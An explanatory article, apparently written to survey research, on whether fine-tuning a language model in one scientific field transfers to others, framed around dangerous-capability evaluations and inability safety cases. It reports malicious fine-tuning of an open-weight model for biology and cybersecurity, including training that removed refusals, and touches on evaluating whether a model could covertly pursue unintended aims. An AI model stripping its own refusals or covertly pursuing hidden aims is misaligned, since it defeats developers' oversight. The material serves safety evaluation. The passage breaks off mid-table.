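# Does training a language model on one scientific field improve it in the next?

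## Transfer gains and why evaluators train on neighbouring fields

Training a finished language model further on one technical field, such as organic chemistry, may also change its scores in nearby fields. Machine-learning researchers call this transfer. Developers usually want the model to improve in the field they train it on, so for most of them transfer is a side effect. It might be more useful to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because it could help them learn about a model's abilities in a field whose material they are not allowed to use.

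Evaluators at government institutes or AI companies may want to know what a model could do after somebody trained it on restricted biology or chemistry, but they mostly cannot do that training and test the result. They may have no lawful access to the material, and collecting it is itself dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) kept sensitive information out of the test questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* because a dataset of it would help attackers. The data can also be expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models that never saw certain biology texts, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that even the harmless substitute data cost over $200,000 to make, and they suspect that hazardous data would be substantially harder to produce.

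Evaluators train a model on an open neighbouring field, measure what changes, and infer the likely effect in the field they care about. Rathi and Radford (2026) made a related substitution in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine to stand in for the dangerous field and biology for the related knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

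### Four kinds of training

Pretraining starts with a network whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are random. The developer adjusts them over an enormous body of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for one fairly small research model. Continued pretraining repeats this process on an existing model with raw text from a single field, such as a large collection of research papers, without anyone supplying questions or marking answers.

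In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example questions with good answers, which the model learns to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies questions and a way of scoring answers. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. These terms are not always used consistently. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, use "fine-tuning" for training on 305 million tokens of scientific text, which is effectively continued pretraining.

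Supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining plausibly teach a model different things, which matters for transfer. Summarising much earlier work, Rathi and Radford claim that pretraining gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training brings them out in a usable form. If that is right, a short run of supervised fine-tuning in a neighbouring field adds little knowledge, and a gain in the target field would mostly come from ability the model already had. Continued pretraining on a whole literature might have a different effect. The difference between the methods is probably less sharp than this, since a long enough run of worked examples also contains many facts.

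*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to release, treats supervised fine-tuning as the best available check for hidden ability and gives less weight to a failed attempt with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts that the model happens to make, so a model that never makes one may stay poor at a task it could have learned from examples. Evaluators have not always followed this advice. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on reinforcement learning. They briefly tried supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity and found it minimally effective.

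### Inability arguments, and how later training undermines them

Evaluators run such checks largely to support an inability argument. This is one form of safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, which the nuclear and aviation industries used long before AI developers took an interest. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) summarise the inability argument as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Unlike other safety cases, it doesn't depend on safeguards holding or on a model behaving well although it could do harm. Goemans and colleagues thought it the simplest and best understood kind, and observed that developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or not.

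Evaluators can argue that a model is unable to do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon, without asking it to try. They show that it fails proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a model unable to do them could not do the dangerous thing either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument of this form that Google DeepMind made for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. To cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended, the model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a good understanding of its own situation. DeepMind used proxy tasks to argue that it lacked at least one of these.

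The safety argument has to cover whatever the model becomes, but a test measures the model only as it is on the day of the test. *Safety Cases* therefore requires the developer to defend a further claim, that the system will stay incapable as it learns or as other people modify it. In its example, a model trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and then infers missing steps in a dangerous process. This is transfer, since the professors need not have taught it anything forbidden. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a broader sample claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Taken literally, that covers training runs the evaluator has never carried out, on data the evaluator has never seen.

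The problem is most acute for open-weight models, which anyone may download and train. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they measured the biology results mostly on benign stand-in tests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model beat OpenAI o3 once, by a single point, and scored lower on the rest. o3 itself was below the level that OpenAI labels High. Wallace and colleagues also listed transfer as a threat, because training for harmless skills such as general science could produce harmful ability as a by-product.

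Even after an effort on that scale, an evaluator's failed fine-tuning is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Goemans and colleagues note that a nation state may hold a high-quality private dataset that the evaluator lacks, and that better examples can produce better performance. They recommend setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a model below it would still fall short of real danger after some later improvement. How conservative the threshold should be depends on how much improvement to expect, which a developer could roughly estimate if they knew how gains in open fields relate to gains in closed ones.

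These evaluations will be useful only for a limited time. *Safety Cases* rates inability evidence as weak on scalability, because systems that can automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

### Transfer gain and retention ratio

An invented example fixes the two quantities that matter most. A model scores 40% on a test of the target field, the field in which the evaluator wants to know its ability. Training on the target field itself raises the score to 60%, a gain of 20 points. Training a fresh copy of the same model on a neighbouring field raises its score on the same target test to 45%. The transfer gain is 5 points, and the retention ratio is 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. With $S_0$ for the starting score, $S_N$ for the target score after training on the neighbour and $S_T$ for the target score after training on the target,

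$$R = \frac{S_N - S_0}{S_T - S_0}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that training on the neighbouring field helped the model as much as training on the target field itself, and 0 means that it had no effect on the target. The ratio can be negative, since further training sometimes weakens abilities the model already had. It is a fair way to compare fields only if both runs use the same method and amount of training. If one run used raw text and the other used worked questions, the ratio would mix the effect of the distance between the fields with the effect of the training method.

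In practice, the evaluator cannot train on the target field, so they see only the 5-point gain and hope to estimate the 20-point gain from it. If pairs of open fields at a similar distance typically show a ratio of 0.25, a 5-point gain from training on the neighbour suggests a gain of about 20 points from training on the target. If the true ratio is 0.5, the gain is 10 points, and if it is 0.1, the gain is 50. Because the estimate comes from dividing by a small, uncertain number, its precision depends heavily on how stable the ratio is from one pair of fields to the next.

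### Facts, reasoning, form and willingness

A transfer gain may come partly from shared facts. Two fields can use the same molecules, instruments or statistical conventions, and a model that learns about them in one field can use that knowledge in the other. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. If so, it should transfer poorly, because the documents that help with one specialty mostly don't help with the next.

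Methods of reasoning seem to transfer more easily between fields. Estimating an order of magnitude or finding the most likely cause of a failed experiment works much the same way in chemistry as in biology.

A third source of transfer gains is practice with the answer format, such as choosing one letter out of four. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which familiarity with the format explained much of the difference between models' scores. To test whether it might also explain their own results, they trained their models on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Scores on a cleaned-up version of WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless biology closely related to the hazardous kind, rose by only about 2 points, whether or not the model's pretraining had included the relevant biology. However, the models had already been trained on a lot of question-and-answer text, and a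 model with less practice might have gained more.

A model's score can also rise because it stops refusing to answer. The released gpt-oss model scored 0 on one of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests because it refused to answer. After their training, it exceeded the human expert baseline on that test. They attribute the gains across their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. Removing refusals need not change ability. In a separate run, they brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

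These four may well fall off at different rates as fields grow further apart. Facts might fade within a neighbouring specialty, while form and willingness could carry over from a field that has nothing in common with the target. The retention ratio would then overstate how much knowledge and reasoning transfer. Suppose, in the invented example, that 4 points of each gain come from practice with the question format, which any field would supply. Knowledge and reasoning then account for 16 of the 20 points and for 1 of the 5, so their retention ratio is 1/16, or about 0.06, rather than the raw 0.25. An experimenter can guard against this by training another copy of the model on a remote field, such as history, in the same format and subtracting that copy's gain from both. Experiments that train on one field or remove one provide direct evidence on whether the four do fall off at different rates.

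### The tests

Most of the scores in this literature come from multiple-choice tests, where random guessing earns 25% if there are four options. A model that scores 50% on such a test does as well as someone who knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest. Scores near chance are nearly useless for measuring transfer, because a model too weak to learn the target field will show no gain from either kind of training. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so poorly on medical questions, even with unfiltered training data, that the scores could not show whether removing medical text had made any difference.

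MMLU is the oldest and most common of the tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, 14,079 of them in the test set. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. Because the questions are divided by subject, a researcher can train a model on one field and test it on another. Grouping the sections takes judgement. O'Brien and colleagues measure benign biology with the high-school and college biology sections and leave out virology because it overlaps with WMDP-Bio, whereas Rathi and Radford count virology as medicine.

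How test sections are grouped can change the result. Li and colleagues tried to erase hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a trained model, a procedure called unlearning. In one model, the college biology score barely moved, from 65.3% to 64.6%, while the virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, about chance. Pooling the two sections would have shown a moderate decline in "biology" and hidden that almost all of it was in virology.

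The sections are also small, averaging about 250 test questions. A score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 5-point transfer gain on a single section is hard to tell from luck. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) remarks that MMLU is now too easy for the strongest models. A model near the maximum score has little room to show a gain, but small research models still score low enough to show one.

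*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder successor to MMLU, with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Wang, Ma and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight mostly small models got right, added harder problems from other sources, and raised the number of options to as many as ten. Questions have 9.47 options on average, so chance level is a little above 10%. The new test also draws more on reasoning. Working through the steps before answering raised the score of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, by 19%, while the same technique tended to hurt on the original MMLU. Of the 120 GPT-4o errors they examined, 39% came from flawed reasoning, 35% from missing specialist knowledge and 12% from miscalculation. GPT-4o is long out of date, but this mix of errors shows that a transfer gain on MMLU-Pro could come from facts or reasoning, which can't be told apart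 from the overall score.

GPQA is narrower and even harder. The survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes it as 448 questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and reports that skilled, motivated non-experts scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It is a reasonable test of whether training in one science helps with hard problems in another, although its small size makes modest gains difficult to detect.

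WMDP-Bio is the test closest to the evaluator's concern. It is the biology part of a benchmark published by Li and colleagues, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The version now in use has 1,273 biology questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning. Specialists wrote four-option questions on knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind, and two further experts checked each biology question for sensitive content. The test therefore assumes that a model's score on neighbouring knowledge indicates how much hazardous knowledge it has. Li and colleagues checked this assumption with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those questions as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. That is encouraging, but two models are thin support for a general rule.

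Evaluators are also careful about what the scores mean. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, so even a middling score needs careful interpretation.

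## Predicting transfer from how similar two fields are

Measuring a retention ratio takes two training runs and a test in the target field. If transfer depends mostly on how similar two fields are, a researcher could estimate it from the domain distance without those training runs. The simplest distances compare the words used in each field. Others compare a model's internal activations on text from each field, or how training on each would change its weights.

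### Five sciences and one small task

In *CiteWorth*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) ran an early test of the idea on a simple task, deciding whether a sentence in a scientific paper needs a citation. They collected about 1.2 million sentences from papers in ten fields, deleted the citation marks and trained models to identify the sentences that had contained one. They then trained a separate model on each of five of the fields and tested every model on all five, 25 combinations in all. They used Longformer, a 149-million-parameter model from an older family that labels text rather than writing it.

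The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that cite something with the share of citing sentences that the model flagged.

| Trained on | Tested on chemistry | Engineering | Computer science | Psychology | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 67.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 62.4 | 68.2 |
| Engineering | 66.6 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 68.1 |
| Computer science | 65.1 | 59.4 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
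| Psychology | 65.5 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| Biology | 66.6 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 | 69.1 |

In every column, the model trained on that field scores best. Computer science has the widest spread. A model trained on engineering lost about 2 points there, and one trained on psychology lost more than 5.

To get a distance, Wright and Augenstein passed sentences from each field through BERT, another early language model, and averaged its internal representation of the words. Each field then formed a cloud of points, with engineering next to computer science and biology next to chemistry. They measured the straight-line distance between clouds and compared it with the scores in each column. Models from more distant fields did worse, and the correlation ranged in size from 0.67 for psychology to 0.87 for chemistry. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect proportion,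 and 0 means no linear relation.)

Each of those correlations uses at most five training fields, one of which is presumably the test field, at a distance of about zero. Some of the correlation therefore reflects only that a model does best on the field it was trained on. The test field also affected scores more than the training field did. Every model scored above 66 on biology, and none scored above 62 on computer science.

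The study has no score from before training, so it gives no retention ratio, but a rough one can be estimated. About 32% of the sentences carried a citation, so a model that flagged every sentence would score about 48. With that as the baseline, training on psychology gave about 0.6 of the gain on computer science sentences that training on computer science gave, and training on engineering gave nearly 0.9. These figures probably overstate how well technical ability transfers, since spotting a missing citation depends a lot on habits of scientific writing that all five fields share. The model is also far smaller than anything an evaluator would now test. The study is still useful mainly for its design, because later studies have also trained on one field and scored the others.

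### Measuring distance between texts

Distance between texts doesn't need a language model at all. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, counted short word sequences. If $N_t$ is the set of distinct sequences in the target text and $N_c$ the set in the training text, their coverage measure is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t|},$$

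the share of the target's sequences that also occur in the training text. If the target has 1,000 distinct sequences and 600 of them turn up in the training text, coverage is 0.6. The measure isn't symmetric. A large general collection may cover most of a small specialist one, while the specialist one covers little of the general. That suits transfer, which need not be equal in both directions either.

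In one study, researchers continued pretraining BERT on seven text collections, including film reviews, tweets, news and medical abstracts, and tested its representations on nine classification tasks. Training on text from a different domain than the task helped in some cases and hurt in others. Coverage and a related measure, based on how often each sequence occurs, had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.96 with the improvements. This is good evidence that overlap in wording matters when the domains are as different as tweets and medical abstracts, but weaker evidence about neighbouring sciences, which would presumably have much closer coverage values.

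Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They studied whether a company should save its specialist data for fine-tuning or mix some of it into pretraining. They expected early mixing to help most when the specialist field is far from ordinary web text, so a good distance measure should predict the size of the benefit. They tested five measures. Three compared the frequencies of single tokens, token pairs and token triples, and a fourth compared an older model's representations of the texts. The fifth was the success rate of a classifier trained to tell samples of the two texts apart.

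Baek and colleagues first tested all five measures in a controlled experiment, training small models to translate English into Japanese after varying how much Japanese the pretraining text contained. Every measure's correlation with the benefit of early mixing was at least 0.85 in absolute value. On real fields, early mixing reduced the model's error by 2.0% on music notation, 1.5% on formal proofs and 0.8% on chemistry. Judged by that benefit, music is the furthest from web text and chemistry the nearest, but the measures differed on which field was nearest. The token-frequency measures correlated with the benefit at only 0.32 to 0.57. The classifier rated music notation the closest to web text, and its correlation went from +0.90 in the translation experiment to −0.98. Baek and colleagues suspect it gave music that rating because the notation, like web text, consists of ordinary keyboard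 characters in regular patterns.

With only three fields, a correlation of −0.98 isn't strong evidence and shouldn't discredit any single measure. When only one ingredient varied, any sensible measure tracked it, but across unlike subjects the measures picked up different kinds of difference and no longer agreed. Only the model's remaining error on a field after training on that field ranked all three fields correctly, and an evaluator cannot obtain that error when the target field is restricted.

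### The SAE-based Transferability Score

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which fields a training run would disturb by examining the model's internal activity beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that re-describes this activity. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number typically takes part in many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one, in which nearly all entries are zero for any given text, and learns to rebuild the original list from the few that are active. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a type of mathematical expression, though how reliably features match single concepts is disputed. For one of the models in this study, the autoencoder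 had 28,672 features.

The method assumes that supervised fine-tuning changes relatively few features. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics, the 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. The model's mathematical accuracy fell sharply when they switched off the features that had changed most, but switching off random features had little effect.

To use this before training, the researchers had to predict which features fine-tuning would change most. A language model can pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and earlier research had found that this resembles fine-tuning in some ways. So they put two worked examples from the training data before a question and recorded how much each feature changed compared with the question alone. They took the 100 features that changed most as their prediction. After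 fine-tuning, 57 of the 100 features that had changed most were among those predicted. A random pick of 100 from the 28,672 features would be expected to match less than one.

The last step scores a target field by how strongly the forecast features respond to it. The simple version adds up their activity on questions from the field. The version that proved steadier puts five worked examples from the target field in the prompt and measures how much those same features shift. With $D$ for the 100 forecast features, $h_j(x)$ for the activity of feature $j$ on question $x$, and $e$ for the worked examples,

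$$\text{STS} = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{j \in D} \big( h_j(e, x) - h_j(x) \big)^2 .$$

A high score means the field relies on the features that training is about to alter, so it predicts a large change in the field's test score.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) on 817 mathematics examples and tested them on the fields of MMLU-Pro before and after. The steadier version of the score had a correlation with the size of the change of 0.81 for Llama, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. Correlations for the simple version ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. Results for Qwen were similar when it was trained on programming (0.77) or health conversations (0.71).

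The score forecasts how much a field will change and says nothing about the direction. In practice the direction was nearly always down. Selected changes in the MMLU-Pro scores, in per cent, were:

| Field | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.8 | −9.29 |
| Physics | −5.7 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Chemistry | −5.39 | −6.36 | −0.62 |
| Computer science | −0.97 | −4.88 | −3.66 |
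| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| Biology | −0.42 | +1.53 | −0.56 |
| History | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.79 |

MMLU-Pro scores fell most in engineering for all three models, followed by physics and chemistry for two of them. Questions in these subjects involve the most calculation, so they are arguably the most similar to the training data. Mathematics scores also fell slightly in two of the models, but training raised Qwen's accuracy on a separate mathematics test from 74.7% to 81.3%. The MMLU-Pro decline may be due more to the answer format than to lost mathematical ability, since the training examples were long written solutions and MMLU-Pro questions require choosing one of ten options.

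There are also reasons to be cautious about the correlations. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept only the fields with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. MMLU-Pro has about 860 questions per subject on average, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 2 points, so many of the small changes in the table can't be distinguished from zero. Engineering is so far from the other fields that it alone could account for much of the relationship.

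*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also links overlap between tasks to harm. It covers 24 pairs of unlike tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Fine-tuning on one task usually lowered the score on the other, and the score fell more when the two tasks depended on more of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the loss, which suggests that the overlap helped to cause it. Fine-tuning can change components that another task uses, and a short run can easily make that task worse.

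If that is right, developers could use the score to avoid side effects. Zhang and colleagues added 220 examples from engineering and law to the mathematics data, split between the two fields in proportion to their scores. The model kept most of its mathematical gain (80.1% against 81.3%) and maintained its performance in both fields. The score is much less useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether training on a neighbouring field raises ability in the target, because a high score is compatible with either a large gain or a large loss.

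The score also correlated poorly with the changes when Qwen learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, because examples in the prompt didn't reliably show which features training would shift. The correlation became strong again when Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually shifted, but those are known only after training. So the method doesn't yet forecast transfer from reinforcement learning, which is used in some of the broader cross-training work on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles.

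Zhang and colleagues also tested the simpler approach, comparing the average representation of the training field with that of each test field. For Qwen, this measure correlated with the size of the changes at only 0.11, whereas Wright and Augenstein's very similar distance had correlated at 0.67 or more. Wright and Augenstein compared different training fields on the same test field, so the difficulty of the test stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues kept the training field fixed and compared test fields, which differ in difficulty and in how much calculation they need. An evaluator choosing the best neighbour for one restricted target would also have a fixed test field, which is the more favourable case, but the supporting evidence for that case is a single small task from 2021.

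### Distance between changes to the weights

Other measures compare how training on each field changes, or would change, the model's weights. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes one that needs no training. For each task, the researcher calculates the direction in which a small training step would push the weights, averaged over ten batches of examples, then measures the distance between the two averages. A small distance should mean easier transfer. An older method, Task2Vec, starts from models already trained on each task. It measures how sensitive each group of weights is to the task and treats tasks with similar patterns as good candidates for transfer. According to *Fishers for Free?* (2025), researchers used it in 2020 to choose a preliminary training task for BERT.

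Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared finished models directly. They subtracted the weights of a pretrained model from those of its fine-tuned version and called the difference a tuning vector:

$$\mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}} .$$

Tanwar and colleagues compared vectors from four models built on the same pretrained Qwen2.5, one each for general chat, programming, mathematics and medicine. They measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. All the similarities were low. The medicine vector had essentially no similarity to the mathematics or programming vectors, the mathematics and programming vectors were partly aligned, and the chat vector was slightly similar to the others.

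The pattern is intuitive, and the models' scores broadly agree with it. The mathematics model did about 80% worse than the medical model on medical tests, while the medical model did only about 23% worse than the mathematics model on mathematics tests. Cosine similarity cannot reflect this difference because it is the same in both directions. It also ignores vector length, and the medical vector was far shorter than the other two specialist vectors, meaning that medical training had changed the weights much less.

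Tuning vectors also mix a field's content with the form of the answers. By definition, subtracting the vector from a fine-tuned model gives back the pretrained one. For a medical model built on Llama 3, this lowered the average score on ten medical tests from 72% to 25%, but the share of validly formatted answers also fell, from nearly 100% to 55%. The pretrained Qwen model already formatted 99% of its answers properly, and subtracting the vector from its medical version lowered the average only from 80% to 74%. Much of the Llama vector probably encoded how to answer, so its angle to another vector reflects answering habits as much as medicine.

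Cosine similarity has been a poor guide to transfer elsewhere. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports that a map of cosines between task vectors looked almost uniform, while a measure based on the models' output probabilities showed clear groups of related tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors taken from a model's activity as it performs a task. It found pooled correlations between cosine and successful transfer of about −0.2 to +0.13, depending on the model. Cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation than the task alone. Each model also had thousands of cases in which two vectors were closely aligned but transfer failed. The study moved vectors between differently worded prompts for the same task, so its results may not carry over to scientific fields.

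A more basic problem for an evaluator is that a tuning vector exists only after somebody has trained a model on the field. For a restricted field, that is the training the evaluator hoped to avoid.

### Calibration on open fields

Before any of these distances can replace a training run, it must be calibrated against measured transfer, which is possible only for pairs of open fields. Using the calibrated distance to predict transfer to a restricted field assumes that open and restricted fields at the same distance show the same transfer. They may not, especially if the restricted material is restricted because it contains details that the neighbouring literature leaves out.

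The measures also need some text from the target itself. Word overlap needs a fairly large sample, and the more stable version of the SAE-based score needs a few worked questions and answers. The evaluator could use harmless stand-in questions, such as those in WMDP-Bio, but would then be measuring the distance to the stand-in, not to the target.

Similar wording can be a poor guide to shared knowledge. A review article and a laboratory notebook about the same protein share most of their vocabulary, but someone who had memorised the review might still be unable to repeat the experiment. Ecologists and epidemiologists write about different subjects but use many of the same statistical models. A measure of distance between texts would put the first pair close together and the second far apart, though the second pair may have more practical ability in common.

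*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on four tasks within materials science, a single subject with a common vocabulary. Training on one numerical property sometimes improved predictions of another, but it did little for classification tasks such as identifying crystal systems, and classification training rarely improved numerical predictions. Most other changes were within the noise, so there was little of the damage that Zhang and colleagues saw. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Research Topic Ontologies* (2025), models learned to judge how pairs of research topics relate to each other. A model trained on physics topics got the best score on medical topics, 87.7%. The task is much the same whatever the topics are, so the distance between physics and medicine hardly mattered.

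## Experiments that train on one field and test on others

The direct way to measure transfer is to train several copies of one model, each on a different field, and test every copy on all the fields. The results form a grid with training fields down the side and test fields along the top. The diagonal cells show the gain from training on the test field itself. Every other cell shows a transfer gain, and dividing it by the diagonal cell in its column gives the retention ratio.

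### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to answer questions. Each copy trained on 5,000 problems from one of four fields (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles) and was tested on all four. The mathematics test had 500 problems, and the science test was GPQA. The logic test used knights-and-knaves problems, in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver has to work out who is who. The puzzle test drew on a collection of 36 kinds of task.

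In their version of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1, $A_i$ is about +1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones.

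The table gives the gain in percentage points on each test, with the retention ratio in brackets.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test (GPQA) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 (1) | +9.0 (0.33) | +9.0 (0.12) | +3.8 (0.14) |
| Science | +20.8 (0.81) | +27.3 (1) | +3.6 (0.05) | +2.3 (0.09) |
| Logic | +24.2 (0.94) | +13.4 (0.49) | +76.6 (1) | +3.4 (0.13) |
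| Puzzles | +18.2 (0.71) | +18.5 (0.68) | +12.8 (0.17) | +26.7 (1) |

Mathematics scores rose by 18 points or more whatever the model trained on. Training on problems about who is lying, which involve no algebra or geometry, raised them almost as much as training on 5,000 mathematics problems. On the logic and puzzle tests, no other field gave a ratio above 0.17.

The grid is far from symmetric. Science training gave 0.81 of the possible gain in mathematics, but mathematics training gave only 0.33 of the possible gain in science. Logic training gave 0.94 of the gain in mathematics, while mathematics training gave 0.12 of the gain in logic. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity could not have predicted these differences. As in Wright and Augenstein's citation task, the test field mattered more than the training field. Every ratio in the mathematics column is above 0.7, and every ratio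 in the logic column is below 0.2.

Some of the differences are less reliable than they look. All four copies began as the same model, but their mathematics scores at the first training step ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, which gives an idea of the noise. If all four copies start from the average of those scores, the ratio for logic drops from 0.94 to 0.79 and the ratio for science rises from 0.81 to 0.86, reversing their order. Yang and colleagues report a single score for each cell and no error bars. The other fields probably gave between 0.7 and 0.9 of the mathematics gain, but the scores are too noisy to rank them.

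The ratios for logic are also low because the logic copy was trained on the same kind of problem that the test contained. It finished at 97.7%, so the 76.6-point gain in the denominator mostly reflects how well a model can master one type of exercise. A test with a wider range of logic problems would probably have given a smaller in-field gain and a larger ratio. The science training problems and GPQA come from different sources, which is closer to what an evaluator would face.

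### How much of the gain is learning to answer properly

Guessing would earn about 25% on GPQA, yet all four copies started between 8% and 11%:

| Trained on | First GPQA score | Final GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10.7% | 19.6% |
| Science | 9.6% | 36.9% |
| Logic | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Puzzles | 10.7% | 29.2% |

A model that guessed on a four-option test would average 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a starting score of 10%. The scores are consistent with a version of GPQA that has about 198 questions, on which a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the starting scores are far too low to be bad luck. Most likely, many answers contained no choice that the grader could read, perhaps because the model never settled on an option. Yang and colleagues do not say how they scored such answers, but the starting scores are hard to explain unless they counted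 them as wrong.

Let $f$ be the share of answers that the grader can read, and $a$ the accuracy of those answers. The score is then

$$S = f \times a .$$

The average starting score was 9.8%. That fits either a model that guesses ($a = 0.25$) and gives a readable answer two times in five ($f = 0.39$), or one that gets 37% of its readable answers right but gives a readable answer only about one time in four. If the model was guessing, about 15 points of the 27-point gain came from learning to give readable answers, and science training also raised its accuracy from 25% to at least 37%. If its accuracy was already 37%, the whole gain could have come from giving readable answers more often, and 5,000 science problems may have taught it no science. The published scores fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require the share of readable answers before and after training.

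The retention ratios depend heavily on which account is right. If a guessing model can reach 25% just by learning to answer properly, 25% is the fair baseline for measuring knowledge and reasoning. From that baseline, science training adds 11.9 points and puzzle training 4.2, so the ratio for puzzles is 0.35 rather than 0.68. The logic and mathematics copies finished below 25%, so they show no gain. Given the standard error, the mathematics copy's 19.6% isn't clearly below chance, but it is no evidence that the model learned any science.

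Training on mathematics came last on GPQA, behind training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, although mathematics seems closer to GPQA because many physics and chemistry questions need calculation. The reason may be the answer format. The science training set consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, like GPQA, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number or an expression. A model that has learned to end on a number may well do so when the answer should be a letter.

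Practice with the form of an answer could explain much of the mathematics column too. Guessing rarely works on open-answer mathematics problems, but the model still has to finish its working and put the answer where the grader looks for it, which it can practise on any subject. Yang and colleagues suspect instead that the model saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything makes what it learned usable. Under either explanation, the neighbouring field taught the model little new mathematics.

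### The order of training

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two fields in succession. The next table gives each field's score after training on that field alone, and how much that score changed when the model also trained on another field. The first figure in each cell is the change when the other field came afterwards, and the second when it came beforehand.

| Test field (score alone) | With mathematics | With science | With logic | With puzzles |
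|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (82.8%) | – | +0.5 / −5.0 | −0.6 / +0.1 | −4.0 / −3.1 |
| Science (38.3%) | −12.9 / +2.5 | – | −0.8 / −0.2 | −0.8 / +0.7 |
| Logic (88.1%) | −2.1 / −0.3 | −5.1 / −7.6 | – | 0.0 / −1.1 |
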